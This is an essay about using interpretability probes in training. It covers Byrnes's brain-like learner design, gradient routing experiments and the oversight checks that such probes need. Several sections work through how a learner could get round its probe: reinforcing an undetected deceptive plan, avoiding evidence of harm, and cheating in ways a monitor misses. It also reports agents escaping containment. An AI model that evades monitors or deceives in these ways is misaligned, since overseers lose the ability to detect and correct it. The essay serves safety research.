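An overseer of a language model should keep the chain of thought out of training, along with at least one detector that works on a different principle from the training probe. The labelled examples used to build that detector should stay out too, because a probe fitted to them may share the detector's blind spots. The overseer also needs a frozen copy of the model from before training and a fixed set of honest and dishonest responses. With these, the overseer can make the comparison described earlier, which separates changes in the activations from changes in the text.

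The records should cover:

- the data, layer and model version behind each detector
- every occasion when its readings affected a reward, a training example, a repaired task or the choice of a model
- how often developers refitted it
- its recall before and after training, including its recall on cases that the penalised probe missed
- its scores for the fixed collection on the original and trained models

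To measure recall after training, the overseer also needs some independent source of labels, such as hidden software tests or careful human review.

A new probe that works after training shows that the information is still in the activations. If every new probe fails, the concept may have disappeared or the probes may be unable to read it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about monitors that read reasoning. An overseer shouldn't count failed probes as evidence that the model has become honest.

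When a held-out detector finds misbehaviour, developers will be tempted to add the detector to the reward, but they would then need another one to check the result. It is safer to return to an earlier version of the model, look for the cause and change the training tasks or data, although each repair still makes the detector somewhat less independent.

Developers should also record how many attempts they make. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compares repeated testing to the multiple comparisons problem in statistics and suggests stricter scrutiny for models that have gone through more rounds of adjustment. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing an audit. If developers audit ten such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. To keep that chance near 10%, they would need a stricter audit that each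 model has only a 1% chance of passing.

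## Brain-like learners: a reward that reads beliefs without changing them

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the critics about language models, except in the case where developers understand a model so well that its bad thoughts can't escape detection by their tools. He thinks this might happen someday but is unlikely. He disagrees with the critics about brain-like learners, which would keep beliefs and desires separate, as he thinks the human brain does.

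Byrnes's main example is compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, but also when they only learn that a friend far away is suffering. They can't see or hear the friend, so the feeling has to come from what they believe. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system can respond to specific activity inside a person's learned world model, and that the brain therefore already uses a form of interpretability-in-the-loop training. This training evidently hasn't stopped people from knowing when their friends are suffering.

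### Why reward thoughts at all

Byrnes is interested in such rewards because he worries about "behaviorist" reward functions, his term for those that depend only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. *Reward Function Design*, a collection of excerpts from several of his essays, argues that nearly all reward functions in the research literature are of this type and that they will eventually produce AI that schemes. Developers can penalise only the lies they notice, so a penalty for lying also penalises getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable system to learn to avoid detection.

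He contrasts this with a thought experiment about himself. A supernatural being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, and the aliens are too far away to affect anyone on Earth. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering would hurt him as immediately as stubbing his toe. The same thought would not lower the reward of a system with a behaviorist reward function.

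The example relies on introspection, and people do accept small benefits that cause great harm to distant strangers. But it illustrates how a reward based on beliefs could add a reason for restraint when nobody is watching.

### The parts of the design

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series that Byrnes began in 2022 and has revised since, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions that evolution built, such as shivering when cold and disliking pain. The two work together as follows:

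1. A "thought generator", roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which can combine perceptions, memories, expectations and plans.
2. Hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors" each use the thought to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Given the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now", one of them predicts a sweet taste.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It then gives the thought an overall score, which Byrnes calls its valence.
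4. If the valence is positive, the brain keeps the thought and may act on it. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and generates another.
5. The thought generator learns to predict what the senses will report next, and the thought assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's signals.

A thought assessor does the same job as a probe. Byrnes gives the example of kittens shivering in the cold rain. A pattern of activity in the cortex helps a person recognise such a scene and reason about what will happen to the kittens. An assessor that predicts crying can use the same pattern, so merely imagining the kittens may bring on tears.

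Desires enter through an assessor that learns from experience to estimate a thought's valence. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes proposes that this estimate is roughly the sum of learned weights, one for each active piece of the thought.

This account can't be complete, because someone who hates traffic likes the thought "I'll avoid the traffic", even though it includes the idea of traffic. In a June 2026 revision, Byrnes suggested that such a person mostly imagines clear roads, though he wasn't sure of the details. He also limited the linear claim to the learned guess, which innate reactions can override. His argument about probes depends on which parts of the system the reward can change, not on linearity.

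### Two sets of weights

Byrnes explains the separation with diagrams, but it can also be written as equations. Let φ be the weights of the world model and b the beliefs it computes from the learner's experience. Let w be the weights of the learner's desires, so that it scores a thought as V = w·b. A probe s takes the beliefs as input and lowers the reward:

r = r_task − λ s(b)

After each experience, the learner makes two updates:

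φ ← φ − η ∇L_pred(φ)

w ← w + α (r − w·b) b

Here L_pred is the error in the learner's predictions of its sensory input, and η and α are learning rates. The second rule moves the desires in proportion to the difference between the reward the learner received and the reward it expected. (Byrnes's full model also accounts for rewards that come later.)

Changing φ would change the beliefs and therefore the probe's score, so one could calculate how to adjust φ to raise the reward. The design never makes that adjustment, which is what Byrnes means by "The loop doesn't close."

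Suppose a learner has two possible beliefs, "friend suffers" and "task done". Finishing the task gives a reward of 0.4, and the probe subtracts 1 if the learner believes a friend is suffering. The learning rate α is 0.5, and the desires start at w = (0, 0).

On the first trial, the learner finishes the task in a way it knows hurts a friend, so b = (1, 1) and the reward is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. It expected a reward of 0, so each weight changes by 0.5 × (−0.6) and w becomes (−0.3, −0.3). The learner now dislikes finishing the task as much as its friend's suffering, because it has only seen the two together.

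On the second trial, the learner finishes the task without hurting anyone, so b = (0, 1) and the reward is 0.4. It expected −0.3, which is 0.7 too low. The weight for "task done" rises by 0.35, and w becomes (−0.3, 0.05). The learner now scores the harmless plan at 0.05 and the harmful one at −0.25. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, w approaches (−1, 0.4), which matches the reward exactly.

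The rewards have changed what the learner wants but not its beliefs. It still believes its friend is suffering whenever the evidence points that way.

### Caring about a friend who is out of sight

The same learner shows why the reward has to depend on beliefs and not just on what the learner sees. Suppose it hears twice about a friend suffering far away, so b = (1, 0) each time. If the reward responded only to visible suffering, it would be 0 both times. The weight for "friend suffers" would shrink from −0.3 to −0.15 and then to −0.075, and the learner would gradually stop caring about absent friends. If the reward responds to the belief, it is −1 both times, and the weight goes from −0.3 to −0.65 and then to −0.825.

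Byrnes uses the example of a spider to make this point in *Social drives 1* (2025). Evolution could build a circuit that detects the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects a spider the person can't see. If the brain punished only the sight of spiders, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Instead, an assessor learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider and triggers the punishment when similar thoughts occur. Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward, because the reward itself extends to new situations.

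An assessor could lose this ability if it kept learning in the wrong situations. When someone is only thinking about a friend, there is no face or voice to confirm that a person is involved, so the assessor might learn that such thoughts don't count. Byrnes proposes that the brain prevents this by letting the assessor that recognises people learn only while innate circuits are detecting a face, a voice or human touch. At other times the assessor keeps working but doesn't change.

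An engineer might describe this as refitting a probe only when trustworthy labels are available. Refitting would also help with drift, which the separation doesn't solve. As the world model keeps learning, the way it represents suffering may change, and a fixed probe could stop working.

Developers would therefore need a counterpart to the innate face detector. This seems feasible for some concepts, since cameras or a simulator can establish whether a person is present. For deception, developers would face the same shortage of labels as with language models. Separating beliefs from desires protects a good probe from one kind of damage but doesn't help developers build one.

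A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that compassion works simply because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful in many other ways. Byrnes replied that usefulness would keep the model accurate but wouldn't keep it connected to the reward, so someone could understand that a friend was upset and feel nothing.

### How a language model differs

A language model uses the same weights, θ, to compute its activations and to produce its output. In a toy example, suppose the activation h = θx represents suffering, where x = 1 is the evidence for it and θ starts at 1. If developers add h to the loss as a penalty and use a learning rate of 0.5, each step lowers θ by 0.5. After two steps the activation is zero, although the evidence hasn't changed.

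In the brain-like learner, only the prediction loss updates the corresponding weight φ. Let this loss be ½(y − φx)², where y = 1 is what the learner goes on to observe. At φ = 1 the loss is zero, so φ stays the same however much the learner is punished for the belief. If something lowered φ to 0.5, the next step would raise it to 0.75.

This comparison overstates the advantage of Byrnes's design because it puts the language model's probe in the loss. If the score is only in the reward, training doesn't directly push the language model to lower θ either, so the separation adds less. Policy gradients still change the weights that compute the activations, and those activations drifted late in Wong and colleagues' training runs. In the brain-like learner, such updates wouldn't reach the world model.

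Goodfire's frozen copies give similar protection, but a frozen copy processes only text the trained model has already written. A probe on a brain-like learner's world model could respond to a plan before the learner had said or done anything. That is probably the design's main advantage over the safest methods for language models, at least for overseers who worry about plans a system doesn't reveal.

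### What neuroscience says about the separation

Everyday experience provides some support, since people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes points out that nobody spends all day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full of cash. One look corrects the belief, however much someone wants the money to be there. If reward trained beliefs directly, wishful thinking should be much more common.

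*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by a researcher who largely agrees with Byrnes, reviews the biological evidence. A 2023 study in *Nature* found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that most of the brain's evolved, specialised instructions are in those regions, while the cortex learns. But regions that control hormones, reflexes and body temperature might need many cell types anyway.

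Songbirds are a closer parallel. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

The songbird also suggests why a separation would be useful. If reward could change a young bird's memory of its tutor's song, the bird could get more reward by remembering that song as more like its own. Young birds end up singing like their tutors, so the memory presumably stays fairly stable while they practise. This evidence is indirect, and a stored song is much simpler than a belief about somebody's feelings.

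Asterisk also describes about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fruit fly, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning. This fits Byrnes's claim that a brain can train many assessors with different signals, but it doesn't show whether those signals change the fly's model of the world.

Other evidence suggests that the separation is only partial. Bao, Chan and Merzenich found in 2001 that stimulating dopamine neurons in rats while a tone played enlarged the area of auditory cortex that responded to the tone. The larger area would presumably make the tone easier to detect, and the stimulation may have worked by marking the tone as worth learning about. But the result still shows that signals linked to reward can change how the cortex represents the world, which rules out the strict claim that reward never affects the belief side.

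In Byrnes's own account, reward can also affect beliefs in several ways. His thought generator combines a model of the world with a system that chooses what to think about, and reward trains that system. The world model also learns to predict valence, among other signals, so people's feelings affect how they sort things into categories. His example is someone who likes religion, dislikes Scientology and concludes that Scientology isn't really a religion. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes that the steering subsystem also directs attention and adjusts how fast parts of the brain learn.

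Some neuroscientists reject the distinction between beliefs and desires. The theory of active inference holds that the brain treats its goals as a kind of prediction and acts to make them come true, which blurs the line between expecting and wanting. Byrnes dismisses this as nonsense, arguing that common sense refutes it. Common sense does distinguish beliefs from desires, but that doesn't establish that the brain uses separate learning rules for them.

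His argument can still hold if reward affects which things a learner notices and how finely it represents them, as long as reward doesn't push beliefs towards forms that the assessors miss. None of the evidence above directly tests whether it does. Byrnes says that there is never a consensus in neuroscience, and he writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his hypotheses need experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring. According to Asterisk, testing them would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

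### Whether compassion is a case of interpretability

One commenter on Byrnes's essay asked what makes the process in his diagram "interpretability" rather than just another system in the brain. Byrnes replied that an interpretability system can be anything that takes activations as input and outputs one or more numbers. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause a model after every step, study its activations for a week and rate them from 0 to 10 for scheming. He agreed there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with one extra output.

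On this definition, many brain circuits count as interpretability. This doesn't affect his argument about gradients, which concerns only whether training changes the activations that the system takes as input, but it weakens the comparison with compassion. Researchers who fit a deception probe want its output to correspond to deception, whereas evolution only needed circuits that led to more surviving offspring. Those circuits may respond to something much cruder than a friend's actual welfare. The brain shows that a reward can depend on learned beliefs for a lifetime, but not that the reward tracks the belief an engineer would have chosen.

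Another commenter found the scheme plausible for spatial tasks, where a reward could depend on whether an object in a person's mental model had moved. The commenter doubted that any such system exists for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for this case, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

1. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person".
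2. An assessor learns which thoughts accompany that signal, so that thinking about an absent friend can switch it on too.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the body's own sensations.
4. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably the other person's, and the steering subsystem responds to it as such. If it regards that person as a friend, pain in the friend produces a negative reward.

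Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent "my friend is sad", because the cortex learns that concept during life. The mechanism Byrnes proposes would solve this difficult problem, because the steering subsystem would only have to detect a feeling at a moment when it probably belongs to someone else.

Byrnes calls the first two steps rock-solid and feels pretty good about the other two. He considers his proposed circuit for compassion much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He also doesn't know which neurons carry the signal that someone is thinking of a person, though he suggests looking for them by tracing connections from the brain's innate face detector. Byrnes has therefore suggested a mechanism, so the commenter was wrong if the claim was that nobody had, but nobody has confirmed one.

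The experiments that Asterisk cites don't settle this either. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. These circuits track how much contact a mouse has had, which is a much simpler thing to track than what another mouse feels.

People may also acquire some concern for others through ordinary learning. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about a person whose joy they had learned to associate with their own rewards, and that the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes could say that the learned association now triggers an innate social reward. A sceptic could answer that the participants had just formed a habit that was slow to fade. If the sceptic is right about compassion in general, the brain would be much weaker evidence that a reward can safely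 depend on beliefs.

### How close existing algorithms come

Byrnes classifies the brain as a model-based, actor-critic reinforcement learner. Such a system uses a model to predict what will happen, a critic to estimate how good that would be and an actor to choose what to do. He says in the introduction to his valence series that the brain's version probably doesn't match any published algorithm exactly. For example, he thinks the brain's reward depends on what the animal is thinking as well as on the state of the world and the action taken, which are the usual inputs in textbooks.

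Researchers use model-based reinforcement learning mostly for games and robotics, and their systems differ in how far they separate beliefs from desires. MuZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and video games, trains its model to predict rewards, the eventual outcome and good moves. It has no separate loss for predicting what it will see, so reward determines much of what the model represents. A probe on MuZero's model would therefore have little of the protection that Byrnes describes.

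Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, comes much closer. Its world model learns to predict what the agent will observe. The actor and critic then train on sequences that the world model generates, and their errors don't change the world model's weights. The world model also learns to predict reward, so the separation isn't complete, but Byrnes's thought generator has the same feature.

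The other half of the design also has a precedent in curiosity rewards, which Byrnes mentions. An agent receives these rewards for encountering something new to it. They depend on what the agent already knows, so they aren't behaviorist. But they respond to how surprising an observation is, whereas a compassion-like reward would have to respond to the content of a belief.

Researchers could test this fairly directly with an agent like Dreamer. They could build a simulated world in which some ways of finishing a task trap another character, fit a probe to the world model's representation of "someone is trapped", and subtract the probe's score from the reward. They would train one version of the agent with the usual separation, which keeps the reward's gradient from changing the world model, and another version without it. Since the simulator records who is really trapped, they could measure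 how many cases the probe misses in each version. If it missed cases equally often in both, the separation would be of little use.

Companies may have reason to avoid the separation even if it works. A model that learns only from prediction can use much of its capacity on details that don't matter for the task, such as the movement of leaves in the background. Letting reward influence the model helps it focus on what matters. A developer looking for better scores could remove the separation with a small change to the training code, without intending any harm to the probe.

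### Giving a language model separate desires

In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes predicted that systems like today's language models would stop improving before they became very powerful and dangerous. These systems have improved a great deal since that interview, which makes the prediction less convincing. If he is wrong, his design will help only if developers can give a language model a similar separation.

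A commenter on his February essay suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a given training signal can change. Developers would apply the gradient from a probe-based reward only to "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". The commenter admitted that such parameters may not exist in a language model, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. It is also unclear whether developers would have to build in the separation between desires and beliefs during pretraining or could locate it afterwards.

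Another commenter described a method from *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* that doesn't change the model's weights. An automated process uses rewards to improve the model's written instructions, and developers read the finished instructions to see what the model has been taught. If they find something like "edit the tests when the problem is too hard", they can delete it or change the training tasks and start again. They give no feedback on the instructions until the end, so nothing during training rewards the process for hiding from them what it teaches the model.

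This resembles Byrnes's separation, with the frozen weights corresponding to beliefs and the instructions to desires. A probe on the frozen model would keep giving the same text the same score, although new instructions could still lead the model into thoughts that the probe misses. The method can also teach only what fits into written instructions, and the commenter doubted that people could still understand the instructions of a sufficiently capable model.

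## How a brain-like learner could still get round its probes

Keeping reward away from a learner's beliefs doesn't stop the learner from choosing plans that its probe misses. Byrnes conceded this on 13 February 2026 in a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He had written that the probe creates no gradient that directly undermines its own accuracy, but in the footnote he called that sentence "a bit oversimplified".

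In his example, a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the learner's world model already contains two plans for deceiving people: plan A, which triggers the probe, and plan B, which doesn't. Prediction errors don't push the learner towards B, and they wouldn't create B if it were missing. But if the learner happens to carry out B, the reward makes the learner more likely to repeat it.

### How quickly an accident becomes a habit

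Suppose a learner uses the update rule from the previous section, with all weights starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Successful deception earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the probe subtracts 2 when it fires. Both deceptive plans include the thought "I am deceiving someone" and a second thought about the method.

The learner tries A and receives 1 − 2 = −1. Its weights for "deceiving" and for A's method both fall to −0.5. Plan B also includes the thought of deceiving, so its score falls to −0.5 before the learner has tried it.

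Then, while exploring, it carries out B anyway and receives a reward of 1. It expected −0.5, so each of the two weights involved rises by 0.75. B now scores 1, which is more than honest work scores. The weight for "deceiving" has gone from −0.5 to 0.25, so after one accidental reward the learner mildly favours deception in general.

A real learner would change its desires more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, B would have to happen 66 times before it scored higher than honest work, and a learner that dislikes B would rarely repeat it. Byrnes also mentions a worse possibility, in which a plan that partly evades the probe earns a little more and the learner approaches B in small steps. In this example, a deceptive plan with a probe score of 0.7 earns −0.4 and one with a score of 0.3 earns 0.4. But a learner that can already earn 0.6 honestly gains nothing from a deceptive plan unless its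 probe score is below 0.2.

Byrnes still considers the design "much less obviously doomed" than training a language model on a probe, because reward can't directly manipulate the structure of the world model. Suppose the probe detects the belief "this customer will come away believing something false". The learner needs that belief to predict what the customer will do next, so learning from prediction errors preserves it. To get round the probe, the learner has to find a deception that the world model already represents in some other way. In a language model, by contrast, training on the probe can gradually turn a detectable deception into an undetectable one.

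This advantage probably shrinks as the learner gains knowledge. A learner that understands human psychology well has many ways to mislead people, and the probe has to cover all of them.

Developers could also stop updating the learner's desires before it stumbles on B, an idea Byrnes discusses in *Reward Function Design*. This would keep the learner from fitting its desires to the probe's mistakes, but those desires would then depend on what it happened to experience first, and it would be unclear how they should apply to concepts it learned later. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a set time is too crude. He is more hopeful about pausing particular updates in particular situations, though he has no full solution.

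### The indirect route from desires to beliefs

Desires can also change beliefs without any gradient from the reward. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains that desires influence what a learner does and pays attention to. Those choices determine what it experiences, and its world model learns from the experience.

His example is a person who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. The person can't believe this just by wanting to, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they found the stories. They then come to believe it through ordinary learning from that biased sample.

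Something similar happens within a train of thought. Byrnes thinks people keep the goal in mind while they brainstorm, and keep going because it appeals to them. Working out how to open a coconut is pleasant because the thought of an open coconut is pleasant. Looking for flaws in your own design is unpleasant because you have to keep imagining that it fails, so people tend to give up early. A learner that loses reward for believing it has hurt someone would also find it hard to investigate whether it has.

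Whether a learner can increase its reward by staying ignorant depends on how the probe's score enters the reward. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 20% chance that its work has hurt a friend, and the penalty equals that probability. It loses 0.2 if it doesn't check. If it checks, it has a 20% chance of losing 1 and otherwise loses nothing, so its average loss is also 0.2. With this penalty, a learner with well-calibrated beliefs therefore gains nothing on average by not checking.

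The learner does gain from not checking if the penalty applies only when the probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, because then only checking can trigger the penalty. If the probe responds only to current thoughts, as human compassion seems to, the learner can also avoid the penalty by thinking about something else.

Developers could reduce the temptation by penalising the probability itself and by making the learner consider the question at regular intervals. People may have a crude version of the second safeguard. A parent whose child is late coming home can't stop imagining what might have gone wrong, however unpleasant the thoughts are. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which desires don't control.

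### How people avoid feeling sympathy

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways someone's suffering can fail to produce sympathy. Because sympathy is unpleasant, people have a motive to bring about these failures as well as to help. The simplest strategy is to look away and think about something else.

An artificial learner could develop similar habits. Suppose a company uses one to manage customer accounts, and it loses reward whenever it believes it has harmed a customer.

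| How people avoid sympathy | What the learner might do |
|---|---|
| They don't think about the sufferer | Leave complaints unread |
| They don't see the sufferer as a person | Think of customers as account numbers, which the probe doesn't recognise as people |
| They see the sufferer as an enemy | Classify people who complain as fraudsters |
| They see the sufferer as unimportant | Treat small accounts as not mattering |
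| They persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine | Look for evidence that complaints are exaggerated |

Seeing customers as enemies or as unimportant would help the learner only if developers copied the way human sympathy depends on how we see others. The other habits could arise with a much simpler reward.

People avoid disapproval in similar ways. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends dislike their interests stops mentioning those interests or finds new friends. He also thinks powerful people surround themselves with flatterers partly because it feels good. An AI system whose reward depended on whether it believed people approved of it might likewise seek out users who were easy to please.

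In these cases a person often ends up knowing less. Byrnes also describes a case in which the knowledge remains but no longer triggers a reaction. He suggests that many autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the arousal caused by eye contact, so overwhelming that they learned in childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid them. They may understand that somebody is angry without having the immediate reaction that other people have. This account of autism is speculative, but an overseer should worry that a learner could similarly answer every factual question about harm correctly without activating its probe.

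Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that they enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. He notes that people rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. They deceive themselves more often about politics, where a false belief has little effect on the believer. An AI system would therefore have the least reason to correct its beliefs about harm when the harm fell entirely on other people.

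He expects any sufficiently capable AI to have this weakness to some extent. He doubts that a system could do innovative science without using its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, and if it does so, its desires will influence what it learns. He adds that a capable system would notice the value of accurate beliefs and develop habits to correct its biases. That is only partly reassuring, because the system would have most reason to correct them where accuracy served its own goals.

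### When the probe goes stale

Because a brain-like learner never stops learning, a probe fitted to its early idea of deception may not detect the forms of deception it learns about later.

The reward can make this worse, because in Byrnes's model a learner's feelings about things affect how it categorises them. Suppose a learner places lies at 0, half-truths at 1 and honest persuasion at 2.5 on a scale that describes their content. It groups half-truths with lies because they are closer. Now suppose the probe detects lies but misses half-truths, so that lies acquire a valence of −1 while half-truths and honest persuasion acquire a valence of +1. With valence as a second dimension, half-truths are √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 from lies but still 1.5 from honest persuasion. The learner may then start to regard half-truths as a form of persuasion.

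The probe's original mistake has become part of the learner's concepts, although the learner was only trying to predict its own experience. A new probe fitted to outright lies would then be even less likely to detect half-truths.

A stale probe also weakens the desires it helped to create, just as the learner in the previous section would stop caring about absent friends if their suffering didn't affect its reward. The change would be too gradual for any single moment to look like a failure. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight for "friend suffers" would halve after about 69 experiences of a friend's suffering.

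Developers would therefore have to refit the probe before those desires faded. They would need new labelled examples that covered the learner's new concepts, with labels from a source the learner couldn't influence. The examples should also include cases the old probe missed, which developers would have to find some other way. While refitting the probe, they could pause updates to the desires that depended on it, which is the kind of selective pause Byrnes has in mind.

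A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested recomputing the probe throughout training from sets of honest and dishonest examples, so that it follows changes in the representation. The commenter also wanted to pass gradients through this process, but developers shouldn't do that in a brain-like learner, because it would let the reward change the beliefs again. Recomputing the probe often would help with gradual changes, but it couldn't make up for examples that no longer covered the ways the learner might deceive.

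### Could gradient routing separate desires in a language model?

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that the previous section mentioned as a possible way to give language models a similar separation. The network computes its output as usual, but the training software then multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it, so each example changes only the weights that the researchers choose.

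In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could finish at a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to choose diamonds, but they could observe only some of these squares, and the agent knew which ones. Trained with ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed but visit nearby ones when not. With gradient routing, observed visits to diamonds updated one module and observed visits to ghosts updated another. Using only its diamond module, the agent did about as well at 5% observation as the alternatives did at 30%.

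The two modules resemble separate desires, but each also had to contain the skill of reaching its target. The grid task was far simpler than anything a language model does.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a variant to confine knowledge to chosen weights. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, directed what it learned about biology into those weights and then deleted them. This slowed its learning of other subjects by 6%. In separate tests, they trained models of 8 million to 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories. The larger the model, the less of what it learned from unlabelled Spanish text leaked into the remaining weights. The trend is encouraging, but a text's language or subject is much easier to label than the desire behind an action.

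In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. They added two sets of weights, called adapters, to a frozen model. Answers that a monitor flagged as cheating updated only one adapter, which the researchers removed after training. Other answers updated both. They also trained the model separately on programming problems with the removable adapter switched off, so that the model would work without that adapter.

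They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that method and cheated in another way about 26% of the time. With gradient routing, it used the detectable method in up to 38% of answers during training but almost never cheated once they removed the adapter. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

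This suggests a different answer to the two-plan problem. Penalising plan A makes it no longer worthwhile, which gives the learner a reason to switch to plan B. Ward and colleagues didn't penalise A, so the model had less to gain by switching to B, and the undetected kinds of cheating never spread.

The method can still fail if the removable adapter doesn't generalize from detected to undetected cheating, or if it absorbs useful skills that are lost when developers remove it. If the model starts to cheat in every answer, it has no honest answers to learn from. The monitors in these reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a probe.

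The method would be hard to transfer to a brain-like learner that never stops learning. Developers would have to let the learner misbehave while it learned, and they could not remove the unwanted desires for good because there would be no final training step.

None of these experiments separated desires from beliefs. The removable adapter might contain an inclination to cheat, knowledge of how to cheat, or both. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents, some of which had cheated. When they told the trained model to cheat, it never tried to, whereas the model without this training cheated on about 30% of tasks. The trained model may have lost the inclination to cheat, or it may no longer have thought of cheating as an option.

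To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the supposed desire weights and check that the model chose differently while its beliefs stayed the same. The model should still recognise cheating, explain how it works and predict when another agent would do it.

It also matters which layers the reward trains. A probe at a middle layer takes in activations that all the earlier layers helped to compute, so any reward that changes those layers can change the probe's score. Developers could train the layers up to the probe on prediction alone and apply reward only to the later ones. The reward then couldn't change the score for a given text. But the later layers might develop their own way of representing deception, and the text they produced would become input to the earlier layers. Alex Cloud, who suggested gradient routing in a comment on Byrnes's essay, asked whether any robust version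 would avoid optimising against the probe "through a more circuitous route".

### Overseeing a learner for its whole life

Developers can switch off a language model's training probe when training ends, but a brain-like learner's probe has to keep working as long as the system learns, because it helps maintain the desires that make the system safe. As with a language model, the probe's own readings can't show whether it still works, so overseers would need separate checks on the learner's beliefs, its desires and what it avoids finding out.

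Overseers could check the learner's beliefs against cases whose answers they know from cameras, records or inspections. Suppose the learner gives each of 200 customers a 10% chance of having suffered harm, and an inspection finds that 60 of them did. The true rate is 30%, so the learner has been underestimating harm, perhaps because it has avoided the evidence. Overseers could also use a second probe that never affects the reward. The separation should keep such a probe accurate for longer than in a language model, but it could still become less accurate as the learner's concepts changed.

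Accurate beliefs wouldn't show that the learner still cared about harm. To check its desires, overseers could present it with imagined plans and see how it scores them. The most useful tests would compare two plans that cause the same harm, only one of which triggers the probe. In the earlier example, plan B scores −0.5 before the accident and 1 after it, so regular testing could reveal the change before the learner had deceived many people. But overseers could include only deceptions they had thought of, and they would have to make sure the learner recognized each one as deceptive.

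Overseers would need a record of both the information available to the learner and the information it used to find out what it avoids. If it opened 90% of routine messages but only 40% of complaints, they should investigate, even if its beliefs about the messages it read were all correct. They could also require it to read a random sample of complaints. If its estimate of harm then rose sharply, it had probably been avoiding bad news.

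When a check fails, developers of a brain-like learner might be able to restore an earlier set of desires and keep everything the learner had since found out about the world, which language models don't allow. But the old desires would refer to the old concepts, so developers would have to test them on the learner's current concepts. They would also need to repair the probe, or the learner would lose the same desires again.

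## Highly capable agents

No published experiment has used a probe to train an agent that plans better than its overseers, so both sides have to rely on argument. Such agents may not be far off. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that groups of AI agents built by leading companies broke out of containment in the summer of 2026, often without the companies' knowledge. These escapes don't show that any of the agents planned a way to evade a probe.

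Critics expect better planning to worsen every weakness of a probe. A strong planner finds rare plans that the probe misses. It may deceive without having any deceptive thoughts, and it may know things that the people who labelled the probe's examples did not. Defenders reply that some features of an agent's thinking could be too useful to disguise, and that developers could act while the agent is still weak.

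### Searching for what the probe misses

Yudkowsky's warning about optimising against a detector applies to any learner. A capable agent adds a second optimiser because it searches through plans itself. Every probe makes errors, so if training has taught the agent to prefer plans with low probe scores, its search tends to select plans on which those errors are large.

If the plans are otherwise equal and the probe's errors follow a bell curve, the largest error in the agent's favour averages about 1.5 standard deviations among 10 plans and about 4.9 among a million. A probe that is accurate on typical plans can therefore be badly wrong about the plan the agent carries out.

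This calculation treats plans as random draws, which real agents don't make. In the discussion under John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter points out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or perhaps a million, so its choice depends mostly on which plans it thinks of. If an agent never thinks of deceptive plans, searching the rest more thoroughly won't lead it to one. The critics therefore have to explain why an agent would think of a deceptive plan after developers had trained it not to.

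### Deception without a deceptive thought

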